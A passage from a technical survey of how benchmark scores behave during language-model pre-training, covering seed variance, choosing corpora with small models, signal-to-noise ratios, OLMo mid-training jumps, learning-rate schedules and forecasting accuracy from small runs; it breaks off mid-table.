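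To compare whole training runs, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family. This gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. Accuracy followed much the same course in every run of a given size, except in two 410-million-weight runs, where the loss suddenly spiked and scores dropped.

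Statistics of the weights, such as their variance, set those two runs apart long before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not use these statistics as an early warning. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably.

Runs with similar scores also gave different answers. On the easier ARC questions and the science test SciQ, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For four-option questions with evenly spread answers, this means two runs chose the same option about 63% of the time. Agreement had been higher after only 1,000 steps, at about 0.7, probably because the models all defaulted to the same wrong answers.

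A standard deviation can also hide sharp differences between runs. Zhao and colleagues followed individual seeds across model sizes on their addition task and found a smooth rise for some seeds and a sudden jump for others.

### Picking the better of two training corpora

Developers often train a small model on each candidate corpus, then train the large model on whichever corpus did best. They rarely find out whether the choice was right, because that would mean training the large model on the rejected corpora too. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison at a modest scale. It trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on 25 corpora with three seeds each, making 1,050 models. The corpora include C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, as well as versions with different filters or mixtures, or with some sources removed. Every full run used 100 tokens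 per weight, so the largest models were trained on 100 billion tokens.

Their main measure is decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of corpora that small and large models rank the same way / all pairs

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Ranking the corpora by the average accuracy of models with 150 million weights on ten multiple-choice benchmarks correctly predicted the better corpus for the 1B models in about 80% of pairs, or about 240, compared with the 150 expected from guessing. By the 6 × N × D rule, the small runs used about 2% of the compute of the large ones.

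A checkpoint from partway through a larger model's training predicted the winner as well as a finished smaller model that had used the same compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, using the kind of fitted curve that Apple's forecasts rely on, but none did better than simply ranking the corpora at one size. A ranking at one size can't show that one corpus will overtake another at a larger scale, but this evidently happened too seldom, or too unpredictably, for the fitted curves to do better.

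The accuracy of decisions varied far more between benchmarks than between methods. ARC Easy gave good decisions with a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. Decisions based on HellaSwag were not useful until the small models reached a certain amount of compute, and then improved steadily. SIQA was hard to predict at every size, and decisions based on BoolQ were little better than chance until late in the 1B models' own training.

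Ranking corpora by loss instead of accuracy can also mislead developers, because loss on general text correlates poorly with benchmark performance at small scale, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Some wrong choices of corpus come from how developers train the small models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the correlation between small and large models' rankings of corpora by validation loss was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

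### Signal, noise and their ratio

Heineman and colleagues used the DataDecide models to ask why some benchmarks give better decisions than others. They define signal over the final checkpoints of a group of models trained with similar compute:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

They define noise over the last n checkpoints of a single run:

noise = standard deviation of the scores / mean score

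The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Dividing each by a mean removes the units, so accuracy can be compared with measures such as perplexity. The variation between late checkpoints serves as a proxy for the variation between seeds.

For models of about 1.5 billion weights, HellaSwag is an example of a good benchmark and BoolQ of a poor one. Here the signal comes from open models by various developers, and the noise from the last 30 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model.

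| Benchmark | Signal | Noise | Ratio from these rounded figures | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 | 39.8 |
| BoolQ | 0.116 | 0.024 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

If the mean score on both tests were 70%, the best and worst models would be 12.6 points apart on HellaSwag, with a standard deviation between checkpoints of 0.35 points. On BoolQ they would be 8.1 points apart, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Two models that differ by 2 points on BoolQ could easily swap ranks from one checkpoint to the next.

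A low ratio can come from noise alone, because the highest and lowest of many noisy scores are always some distance apart. If 25 equally good models had normally distributed scores, the range would average about 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio of 4 is no evidence that the benchmark separates the models.

Even so, this definition is better than the earlier one from Madaan and colleagues, who divided a benchmark's mean score by the standard deviation between seeds. Their measure gave 52 for MMLU by letter and 46 for ARC-Challenge, although their models were guessing on MMLU and scoring well above chance on ARC-Challenge. A benchmark can get a high value on that measure just because every model guesses equally well.

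Across benchmarks, the new signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy when models of 60 to 750 million weights were used to predict the ranking of the 1B models. Signal alone and noise alone had little correlation with decision accuracy. Heineman and colleagues chose this definition of signal from more than 20 because it fit best, which slightly inflates the correlation. But using the standard deviation between models instead of the range worked almost as well, so the result doesn't depend much on that choice.

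When Heineman and colleagues predicted the 13B OLMo 2 model's benchmark scores from smaller models, their errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the 13B model's score was noisier, with a correlation of 0.65. This is partly because the score being predicted varies between checkpoints. If it varies by 2% over the final checkpoints, a forecast that misses by 0.5% was partly lucky. MMLU, SIQA and TriviaQA had similar errors, of around 2% to 3%, but different amounts of noise, and the error on the least noisy of the three is the most informative.

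### Replacing accuracy with bits per byte

Bits per byte, a continuous measure, had the largest effect of the remedies that Heineman and colleagues tried. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For a 20-byte answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024, that is 10 bits divided by 20 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte. The calculation does not use the wrong options.

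The table compares it with each benchmark's usual score, which is accuracy, exact match or, for HumanEval, the share of programs that work. The ratios are for 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns show how often two corpora ranked in the same order with 150M models as with 1B models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
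|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| ARC, easier questions | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
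| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and the error in forecasting the 13B model fell on 73%. But on SQuAD, the relative error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

These gains are less useful than they look, because the last column scores both the small and large models in bits per byte. It shows that small models can be used to predict which corpus will lead the large model to give the right answers a higher probability, but a developer usually wants to know which corpus will lead it to answer more questions correctly.

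In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues ran that harder test, using the probability of the correct answer in small models to predict accuracy in the 1B models. This picked the better corpus more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, with 0.01% of the large models' compute. That is roughly enough to train a model of 10 million weights on 1 billion tokens, and such a model could hardly write a working program. On GSM8K and another mathematics test, however, the predictions were close to chance. They exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also scored the large models by probability, so the improvement on GSM8K in the table probably doesn't extend to accuracy in solving the problems.

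The advantage of probabilities also shrinks with scale. Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the large models' compute, accuracy tended to give better decisions. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' point about the wrong options.

### Dropping subtasks and averaging scores

Some benchmarks average scores over many subjects, and a few noisy subjects can make the average less reliable. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the top 16. Decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points, even though the test was much shorter. On AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model, keeping only six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

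Ai2 suggests that a low ratio may point to badly written questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence. The results on benchmark size are clearer. Adding questions helped up to about 1,000 but often did little after that. A set of 300 of the easier ARC questions had less noise than all of AutoBencher.

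The simplest remedy is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. Unlike the merging that LLM-jp tried, this doesn't change the weights. Averaging over five checkpoints for both the 60M and the 1B models raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 62% to 77% with the usual scores, and from 69% to 71% with bits per byte. Single benchmarks gained much less. With the usual scores, HellaSwag rose from 71.1% to 72.3% and SIQA from 55.6% to 56.7%, while WinoGrande fell slightly. Averaging the small models' scores also reduced the error in forecasting the 13B model on 20 of 30 tasks.

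Averaging scores across checkpoints also helps during a run. Heineman and colleagues ranked partly trained 1B models on different corpora and checked whether the ranking held at the end of training. At almost every stage, a moving average of each model's scores predicted the final ranking better than the latest checkpoint's score did.

### Which benchmarks to use early in training

For models of up to about 1 billion weights, the easier ARC questions and MMLU in cloze format are the best of the familiar tests for comparing corpora. HellaSwag has the steadiest curve within a run, but small models trained on different corpora get such similar scores that accuracy on it is only a fair guide to which corpus is better. PIQA is about as good as HellaSwag for comparing corpora. TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions give good curves in 7B models, but 150M models probably answer too few questions correctly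 for TriviaQA to separate the corpora well.

SIQA, WinoGrande, BoolQ, GSM8K and MMLU by letter are poor choices at this stage. In PolyPythias, every model stayed at chance on WinoGrande. The reading tests do badly as a group. Even SQuAD, which had a high ratio at 1B, gave the right decision only 60% of the time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later Ai2 model family, notes that models usually switch between favouring "yes" and favouring "no" on BoolQ, so their scores jump without any change in how well they read. Ai2 dropped the test for this reason. It also stopped sampling 1,000 questions from larger benchmarks and went back to the full sets where it could.

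*NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), the proposal for a contest to design better early tests, describes standard benchmarks as unable to separate models below 7 billion weights in roughly the first 200 billion tokens. That is true of the poor choices above but too broad for the rest, which separated DataDecide's models even though the largest saw only 100 billion tokens.

The right choice changes as models grow. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio at the four sizes of OLMo 2.

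| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| WinoGrande | 14.1 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| SIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

HellaSwag loses most of its ability to tell models apart once they are strong, because strong models all score about the same, while MATH becomes useful once models can solve some of the problems. The signal comes from models by different developers, who may have prepared for these tests to different degrees, so the ratios probably overstate how well a benchmark would separate two similar recipes.

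Even on good benchmarks, the ranking of models can depend on how they are scored. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six Norwegian 2B models, each trained on a different corpus, in two plausible ways. One used accuracy in the cloze format, and the other used the probability of the correct letter. The methods also differed in several ways in how they combined the tasks. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, with 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order. The corpus that came first under one method came last under the other. Across 26 models in four languages, Qian and colleagues found that the cloze format and answer probabilities work best for small models, while the letter format and accuracy become more competitive for larger ones.

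### Smooth curves and easy tests

A developer who keeps only the benchmarks with steady curves may end up with easy tests, such as HellaSwag, that resemble ordinary web text. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) questions whether HellaSwag measures commonsense at all, because it contains nonsensical text and a model may be able to find the right ending without reading the prompt. Scores on such a test could rise steadily mainly because the model is getting better at predicting that kind of text.

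DataDecide provides some support for this worry. At most small sizes, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted the better corpus as well as the probability of the right answer did. This total doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it can't measure whether the model knows them. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text on the subject the model has seen, which is close to what Kim and colleagues measured by counting words.

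But familiarity with the subject did help to predict accuracy on MMLU and working programs on HumanEval, neither of which is easy for a 1B model. Easy tests don't always have a higher signal-to-noise ratio either. The ratio is lower for a test that every model passes, and at 32 billion weights it is higher for MATH than for HellaSwag.

The objection is most serious for abilities that small models lack. In DataDecide, no measure of small models' performance predicted which corpus would help a 1B model solve mathematics problems, so a developer who relied on the predictable benchmarks would choose a corpus without regard to mathematics. A high ratio shows that a benchmark separates models consistently, but other evidence is needed to show that the models differ in the intended ability. One check, used in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), is whether models' ranks on one benchmark predict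 their ranks on another test of the same ability.

Ai2 made an exception of this kind for Olmo 3. CruxEval, which measures how well a model predicts the inputs and outputs of short programs, was too noisy to include in the average. Ai2 kept it because it tested something the other benchmarks did not, and reported its score separately.

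## OLMo: what happens to scores when training enters a new stage

Many developers end pre-training with mid-training, a short stage on a smaller and more carefully selected mix of text, during which they also shrink the weight updates. Scores can rise sharply during this stage. The 7B model in Ai2's OLMo 2 family scored 24.1% on GSM8K after about 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training, and 67.5% after mid-training on samples of 50 billion tokens. Ai2 publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 and its successor Olmo 3, along with test runs that help separate the possible causes of such a jump.

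### Scores before and after mid-training

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives scores at the end of both training stages for four model sizes. The first stage covered at least 4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. In the second stage, Ai2 mid-trained the 1B model once, on 50 billion tokens. It mid-trained each of the larger models three or four times, on 50 to 300 billion tokens in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights.

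Each cell shows the score before and after mid-training. In DROP, the model has to work out names, counts and differences from a passage. The trivia and reading scores include partial credit.

| Benchmark | Kind | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
| WinoGrande | Commonsense | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 79.4 → 81.5 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
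| TriviaQA | Trivia | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | Trivia | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 34.6 → 46.7 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| DROP | Reading | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| MMLU | Exams | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

Commonsense scores changed least. WinoGrande changed by about 2 points at most, close to the noise on a test of that size. GSM8K changed most, by 23 to 43 points, followed by DROP. After mid-training, the 7B model scored higher on GSM8K than the 32B model had before mid-training, although the 32B model had used roughly seven times as much compute.

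During mid-training, MMLU scores rose by 2 to 4 points in the three larger models but by 17 in the smallest, the 1B model. That model had been close to chance on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and its ARC-Challenge score rose from 26.1% to 51.3%. It had used about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, within the range where other models first learned to answer with a letter, so mid-training may mainly have taught it the answer format.

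*How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints from the whole 7B run on How2Bench, a test of writing step-by-step instructions. The score rose from 7.1 to 10.4 over the last 3 trillion tokens of the first stage, and then to 22.3 in mid-training. Plotted against tokens, the curve looks nearly flat and then almost vertical at the end.

In Olmo 3's third stage, Ai2 increased the maximum length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. *Olmo 3* reports most stage-by-stage scores as averages over groups of tests. The mathematics group consists of GSM8K, a variant of it and MATH, and the mixed group covers HellaSwag, WinoGrande, trivia, reading and some basic skills.

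| Model and tests | After the first stage | After mid-training | After long-context training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| 7B, MMLU | 62.3 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 7B, mixed group | 68.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| 32B, mathematics | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| 32B, MMLU | 71.7 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| 32B, mixed group | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

Mathematics scores fell by 5 to 8 points in the last stage, while the other scores hardly changed. A third of the text in that stage came from long documents, mainly scientific papers, and the rest from the mid-training mix. In an early trial, Ai2 found that scores on a selection of ordinary benchmarks fell by 2.5 points when two thirds of the text was long, compared with 0.8 points when one third was. A score can therefore fall late in training because the model is being trained for an ability that the benchmark does not test.

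### Three learning-rate schedules

A high learning rate lets the model learn quickly, but the large updates tend to overshoot, so the weights keep jumping around the values that would give the lowest loss. A low rate lets the weights settle. Runs usually begin with a warmup, during which the rate climbs to its peak, and schedules differ in how they change the rate after that.

A constant schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak. The loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, without the extra drop that comes from smaller updates. The developer can stop or extend such a run at any time.

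A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run:

rate = m + (p − m) × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

Here p is the peak rate, m the final rate, t the number of tokens so far and T the planned total. If m is a tenth of p, the rate halfway through is 55% of the peak. The benefit of smaller updates appears gradually, so the curve has no obvious bend. But the developer has to choose T in advance.

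A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. For example, the recipe in *ArchSpace* (2026), a project for recording research on model architectures, has a warmup of 2,000 updates and cuts the rate to a tenth of its peak over the last 20% of the run. Until the decay begins, loss and scores change as they would at a constant learning rate. Then the loss drops and the scores climb within a small part of the run.

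For OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 planned a cosine schedule over 5 trillion tokens but stopped it at 4 trillion, when the learning rate was at about 19% of its peak by the formula above. It then lowered the rate linearly to zero during mid-training. The jump in scores therefore coincided with both the final drop in the learning rate and a change in the training data.

Ai2 also tested how much the learning rate before the decay matters by training versions of the 7B model at four peak rates, the highest four times the lowest. The higher rates gave lower loss at first, but the lowest rate eventually gave lower loss than each of them, in one case only well after 200 billion tokens. Ai2 then took each version at 300 billion tokens and lowered its learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. All four ended at nearly the same loss, and their average scores on nine multiple-choice tests ranged from 62.5% to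 64.1%.

Most of the difference between these runs was therefore temporary. Their losses before the decay ranked them clearly, but that ranking was almost useless for predicting how the finished models would compare.

### Separating the decay from the new data

Ai2 started several runs from the same 7B checkpoint, at 4 trillion tokens, to separate the effect of lowering the learning rate from the effect of changing the data. Each run lowered the learning rate to zero over 50 billion tokens, but the runs trained on different text. One used the same mix as the first stage, so its gains can't come from better data. The scores in the GSM8K column are based on only 200 questions.

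| Text during the decay | Multiple-choice average | Written-answer average | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Same mix as before | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Selected web and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Selected text and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Selected text and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
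| Selected text, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

With the fullest data mix, the multiple-choice average rose 6.1 points and MMLU rose 3.3. Decaying the learning rate without changing the data mix raised them by 4.4 and 2.0 points. It raised the written-answer score by only 1.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the fullest mix, and GSM8K fell by 1.5 points, which is well within the noise for 200 questions. Decay therefore explains most of the late jump on multiple-choice tests, while new data explain the jump in mathematics.

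This comparison does not fully separate the effect of the lower learning rate from that of the new data. The run on the old mix also saw 50 billion more tokens, but these probably added little because they were only about 1% of what the model had already seen. A bigger problem is that no run used the new data without lowering the learning rate. The mathematics data might have helped less if the updates had stayed large.

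Averaging the weights of several mid-training runs is a third possible cause, but it made little difference. When Ai2 rescored OLMo 2 7B for *Olmo 3*, the average mathematics score was 12.7 after the first stage, between 40.4 and 41.4 after each of the three mid-training runs, and 41.7 when their weights were averaged. For the 32B model, averaging added about 2 points to a gain of 18.

Two 100-billion-token trial mixes for Olmo 3 isolate the effect of data more clearly. One left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and the other left out question-answering and instruction data.

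| Mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Web, mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The choice of mid-training text changed the mathematics average by 33 points and the multiple-choice average by almost 9 points in the opposite direction. The final mix kept most of both gains. How much a score jumps in mid-training therefore depends heavily on which abilities the developer chose to favour, and that choice can't be inferred from the first-stage curve.

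### Why a mid-run score understates the data

A checkpoint from the middle of a run scores lower than a model trained to stop at that point, because the checkpoint's learning rate has not finished decaying. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EvoLM*, a study of more than 100 models with up to 4 billion weights. Checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run scored lower than models trained on the same number of tokens with a complete learning rate schedule.

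On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, the learning rate is still at 97% of the peak after 20 of 160 billion tokens, and at 87% after 40 billion. The separately trained models had finished their decay by those points. A mid-run score therefore understates how well a model can do after training on the same amount of text, because the model's updates are still large.

The shortfall shrinks towards the end of the run, which also makes the score curve steeper there. Part of the late rise on a cosine schedule comes from the falling learning rate, so a developer who attributes the whole rise to more text will overestimate the benefit of a longer run. In Qi and colleagues' 1B models, each with a fully decayed learning rate, average accuracy on six commonsense and science tests rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, but by less than one percentage point between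 80 and 160 billion.

Plots against loss, such as Zhipu AI's, suffer less from this problem, because the decay lowers the loss as well as raising the score.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule reduces the training needed for fair measurements. Suppose a developer wants finished models at 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens. Four cosine runs would take 300 billion tokens in total. The developer could instead train one model to 160 billion tokens and branch off at 16, 32 and 64 billion, decaying the learning rate over the next 4, 8 and 16 billion tokens respectively, for a total of 188 billion.

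Even short decays take a lot of compute for large models, so Ai2 considers them practical for checking the progress of a 7B model but not a 32B one. As a partial substitute, it averaged the weights of four Olmo 3 32B checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart.

### Training data that resemble the benchmarks

Ai2 designed OLMo 2's mathematics data to be close to GSM8K. The data included GSM8K's training problems, 7,924 copies of such problems with different numbers, and a large set of machine-written problems in the same style. Ai2 looked at only 200 of the 1,319 test problems while choosing data and reported the final score on the other 1,119. This helps prevent Ai2 from raising the score by choosing data to suit particular test questions, but training on similar questions can still raise it.

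A very small amount of mathematical text was enough to raise the model's GSM8K score. In one trial, Ai2 continued training the 7B model on 576 million tokens, about 200 million of them mathematical. Its score on a 200-problem subset of GSM8K rose from 28.5% to 63.5%, while its MMLU score rose by only 0.3 points.

The form of the solutions mattered as much as their content. The score was 25.0% when Ai2 used machine-written problems with solutions in Python code, and 65.5% when a language model had rewritten the solutions in ordinary language. The second run also had twice as many tokens, but that can hardly explain the 40-point gap. In the earlier comparison, instruction data without mathematical sources had raised the score to 46.0%. Some of the jump on GSM8K therefore probably came from learning to set out an answer in words, using arithmetic the model could already do.

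The format of training data can also ruin a score. For Olmo 3, Ai2 tested instruction data containing the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. The model produced these tokens in its answers, which the scoring program couldn't read, and GSM8K fell to 0. When Ai2 wrote the markers as ordinary text, the score was 46.0%.

Leaked test questions are a more serious problem than similar ones. Before the final Olmo 3 runs, Ai2 searched its mid-training data for benchmark questions and found entire validation and test sets, many of them in existing public collections. It then compared two runs of 100 billion tokens, with and without the leaked material. Removing the material clearly lowered scores on DROP, SQuAD and MATH, but the GSM8K score rose, even though that whole test had leaked. Ai2 cites an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked questions were formatted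 differently from the test.

These drops overstate the effect of memorising test answers. Ai2 removed training questions as well as test questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP, so the model trained on the cleaned data also saw fewer legitimate examples.

Many of the DROP questions came from Flan, an instruction collection that OLMo 2 had also used, with a simpler check for leaks. This casts some doubt on OLMo 2's 20-point gain on DROP. But in Ai2's trial mixes, adding instruction data raised the written-answer average by half a point or less, while adding mathematics raised it by about 6 points. Practice with numbers is therefore a plausible cause of much of the gain.

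Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who showed that practice questions make MMLU scores rise above chance earlier, argue that such practice distorts comparisons between models. In their data, newer models did better than older ones on MMLU and GSM8K at equal compute, but the advantage largely disappeared once all the models had the same practice. A later paper from the same group, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, evaluates models by fine-tuning each one on a benchmark's training questions before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this raised the average agreement between the rankings from different benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.74, where 1 means the same order.

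If a score jump during mid-training is only preparation for the test, it should vanish when the earlier checkpoint gets the same practice. Qi and colleagues ran a similar experiment, fine-tuning 1B models on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs derived from GSM8K and MATH. A model that went straight from general pre-training to fine-tuning scored 6.0% on a corrected version of GSM8K, while one that trained on 50 billion tokens of mathematical web pages before fine-tuning scored 19.3%. Both models had practiced the format, so the extra mathematical text must have taught something that a short round of practice does not.

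### Choosing a checkpoint to train further

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pre-training, and often apply reinforcement learning as well. The checkpoint with the best pre-training score is not always the best starting point for this further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) showed that OLMo-1B, an earlier Ai2 model, scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning if it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

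Qi and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They gave 1B models between 20 and 320 billion tokens of general pre-training, then trained them all further on the same mathematics data. They scored each model on its most common answer across 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 8% to 15% as general pre-training increased from 20 to 80 billion tokens, but only to 17% at 320 billion. On other reasoning tests, several measures fell beyond 160 billion tokens. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) likewise reports that longer pre-training kept lowering the loss on text similar to the fine-tuning data, while loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly.

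A likely reason is that a long-trained model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, so the same fine-tuning erases more of what it had learned. If so, developers could reduce the damage by training toward weights that can shift with little change in the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested three ways of doing this on models of 20 to 150 million weights: a method that optimizes for such weights directly, higher learning rates, and a shorter learning-rate decay. All three improved results after further training. Using the direct method in a short mid-training phase also reduced forgetting by 31% when OLMo 2 1B was later trained on mathematics problems.

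The benefit of a shorter decay makes it harder to judge checkpoints by their scores, because decay raises those scores at the end of pre-training. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) cites a finding by Yano and colleagues that decay can improve pre-training results but lead to worse results after fine-tuning than a constant learning rate. The paper also found that the gains from averaging checkpoints did not reliably last through further training. A developer might therefore do better to measure progress on a decayed or averaged copy and continue training from the original weights.

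In other cases, the earlier scores were a good guide to the later ones. Ai2 fine-tuned models trained on three successive versions of the Olmo 3 mid-training mix. The models averaged 49.7, 50.7 and 53.1 before fine-tuning, and 35.2, 35.3 and 37.3 on a different set of tests afterwards. The third version was clearly ahead both times, but the second version's one-point lead over the first almost disappeared after fine-tuning.

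*Before They Can Solve* (2026) fine-tuned three base models from Nvidia and Alibaba in the same way on programming tasks. The models then solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Three measures taken before fine-tuning had ranked them in the same order. With only three models and such large gaps between their scores, this is weak evidence that the measures can rank similar checkpoints from a single run. *The Magic Correlations* examined whether rankings from pre-training persist after fine-tuning and found that their reliability varied dramatically.

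The safest way to compare candidates is to fine-tune each one briefly, as Ai2 did, but even this can miss differences. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model and trained each on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pre-training. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. But after identical further training, either on preferences between answers or by reinforcement learning, they differed widely.

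## Apple's accuracy law: forecasting a large run's scores from small runs

A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run can only forecast the model's scores from the results of smaller models. The usual method uses those results to predict the large model's loss, then predicts its accuracy from that loss. In December 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reported in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that predicting accuracy directly from training compute worked better. Their formula has two fitted numbers, and its predictions missed by about 2 points on average.

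Other researchers have found that benchmark forecasts fail more often than they work. Much of the disagreement is about how far the conditions of Apple's experiments hold elsewhere.

### Loss first, then accuracy

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe Ai2's version of the two-step method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a scaling ladder, a set of models that share one recipe and use increasing amounts of compute. Its 16 models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, and they trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per weight. They used the ladder to predict the scores of OLMo 2 7B and 13B before mid-training, after about 4 and 5 trillion tokens respectively.

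Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the 7B model's compute and 1.3% of the 13B model's. Every ladder model had completed its learning-rate schedule, so Ai2 briefly decayed the 7B model's learning rate to make the comparison fair.

The first step fits the familiar scaling law to task loss, which is the bits per byte of the correct answers on one benchmark.

The second step turns task loss, L, into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

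accuracy = top − drop / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

Here "top" is the accuracy that the curve approaches as the loss falls, and "top − drop" is the accuracy of a very weak model. L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

Splitting the forecast into two steps gives the second step far more data. The first step can use only the 16 finished models. But models of different sizes had about the same accuracy at the same task loss, even partway through training, so Bhagia and colleagues could fit the second step's sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints. They smoothed the scores over five checkpoints, dropped the first tenth of each run, and added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve from taking an absurd shape.

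They used eight tests in the cloze format and left out BoolQ and WinoGrande as too noisy. The first three columns of the table give relative errors for the 7B model: the error in task loss, the error in accuracy when the sigmoid is given the true task loss, and the error in accuracy when it is given the predicted task loss. The last two columns give the complete forecast's error in percentage points.

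| Benchmark | Loss | Accuracy from true loss | Accuracy from predicted loss | 7B, points | 13B, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| SIQA | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
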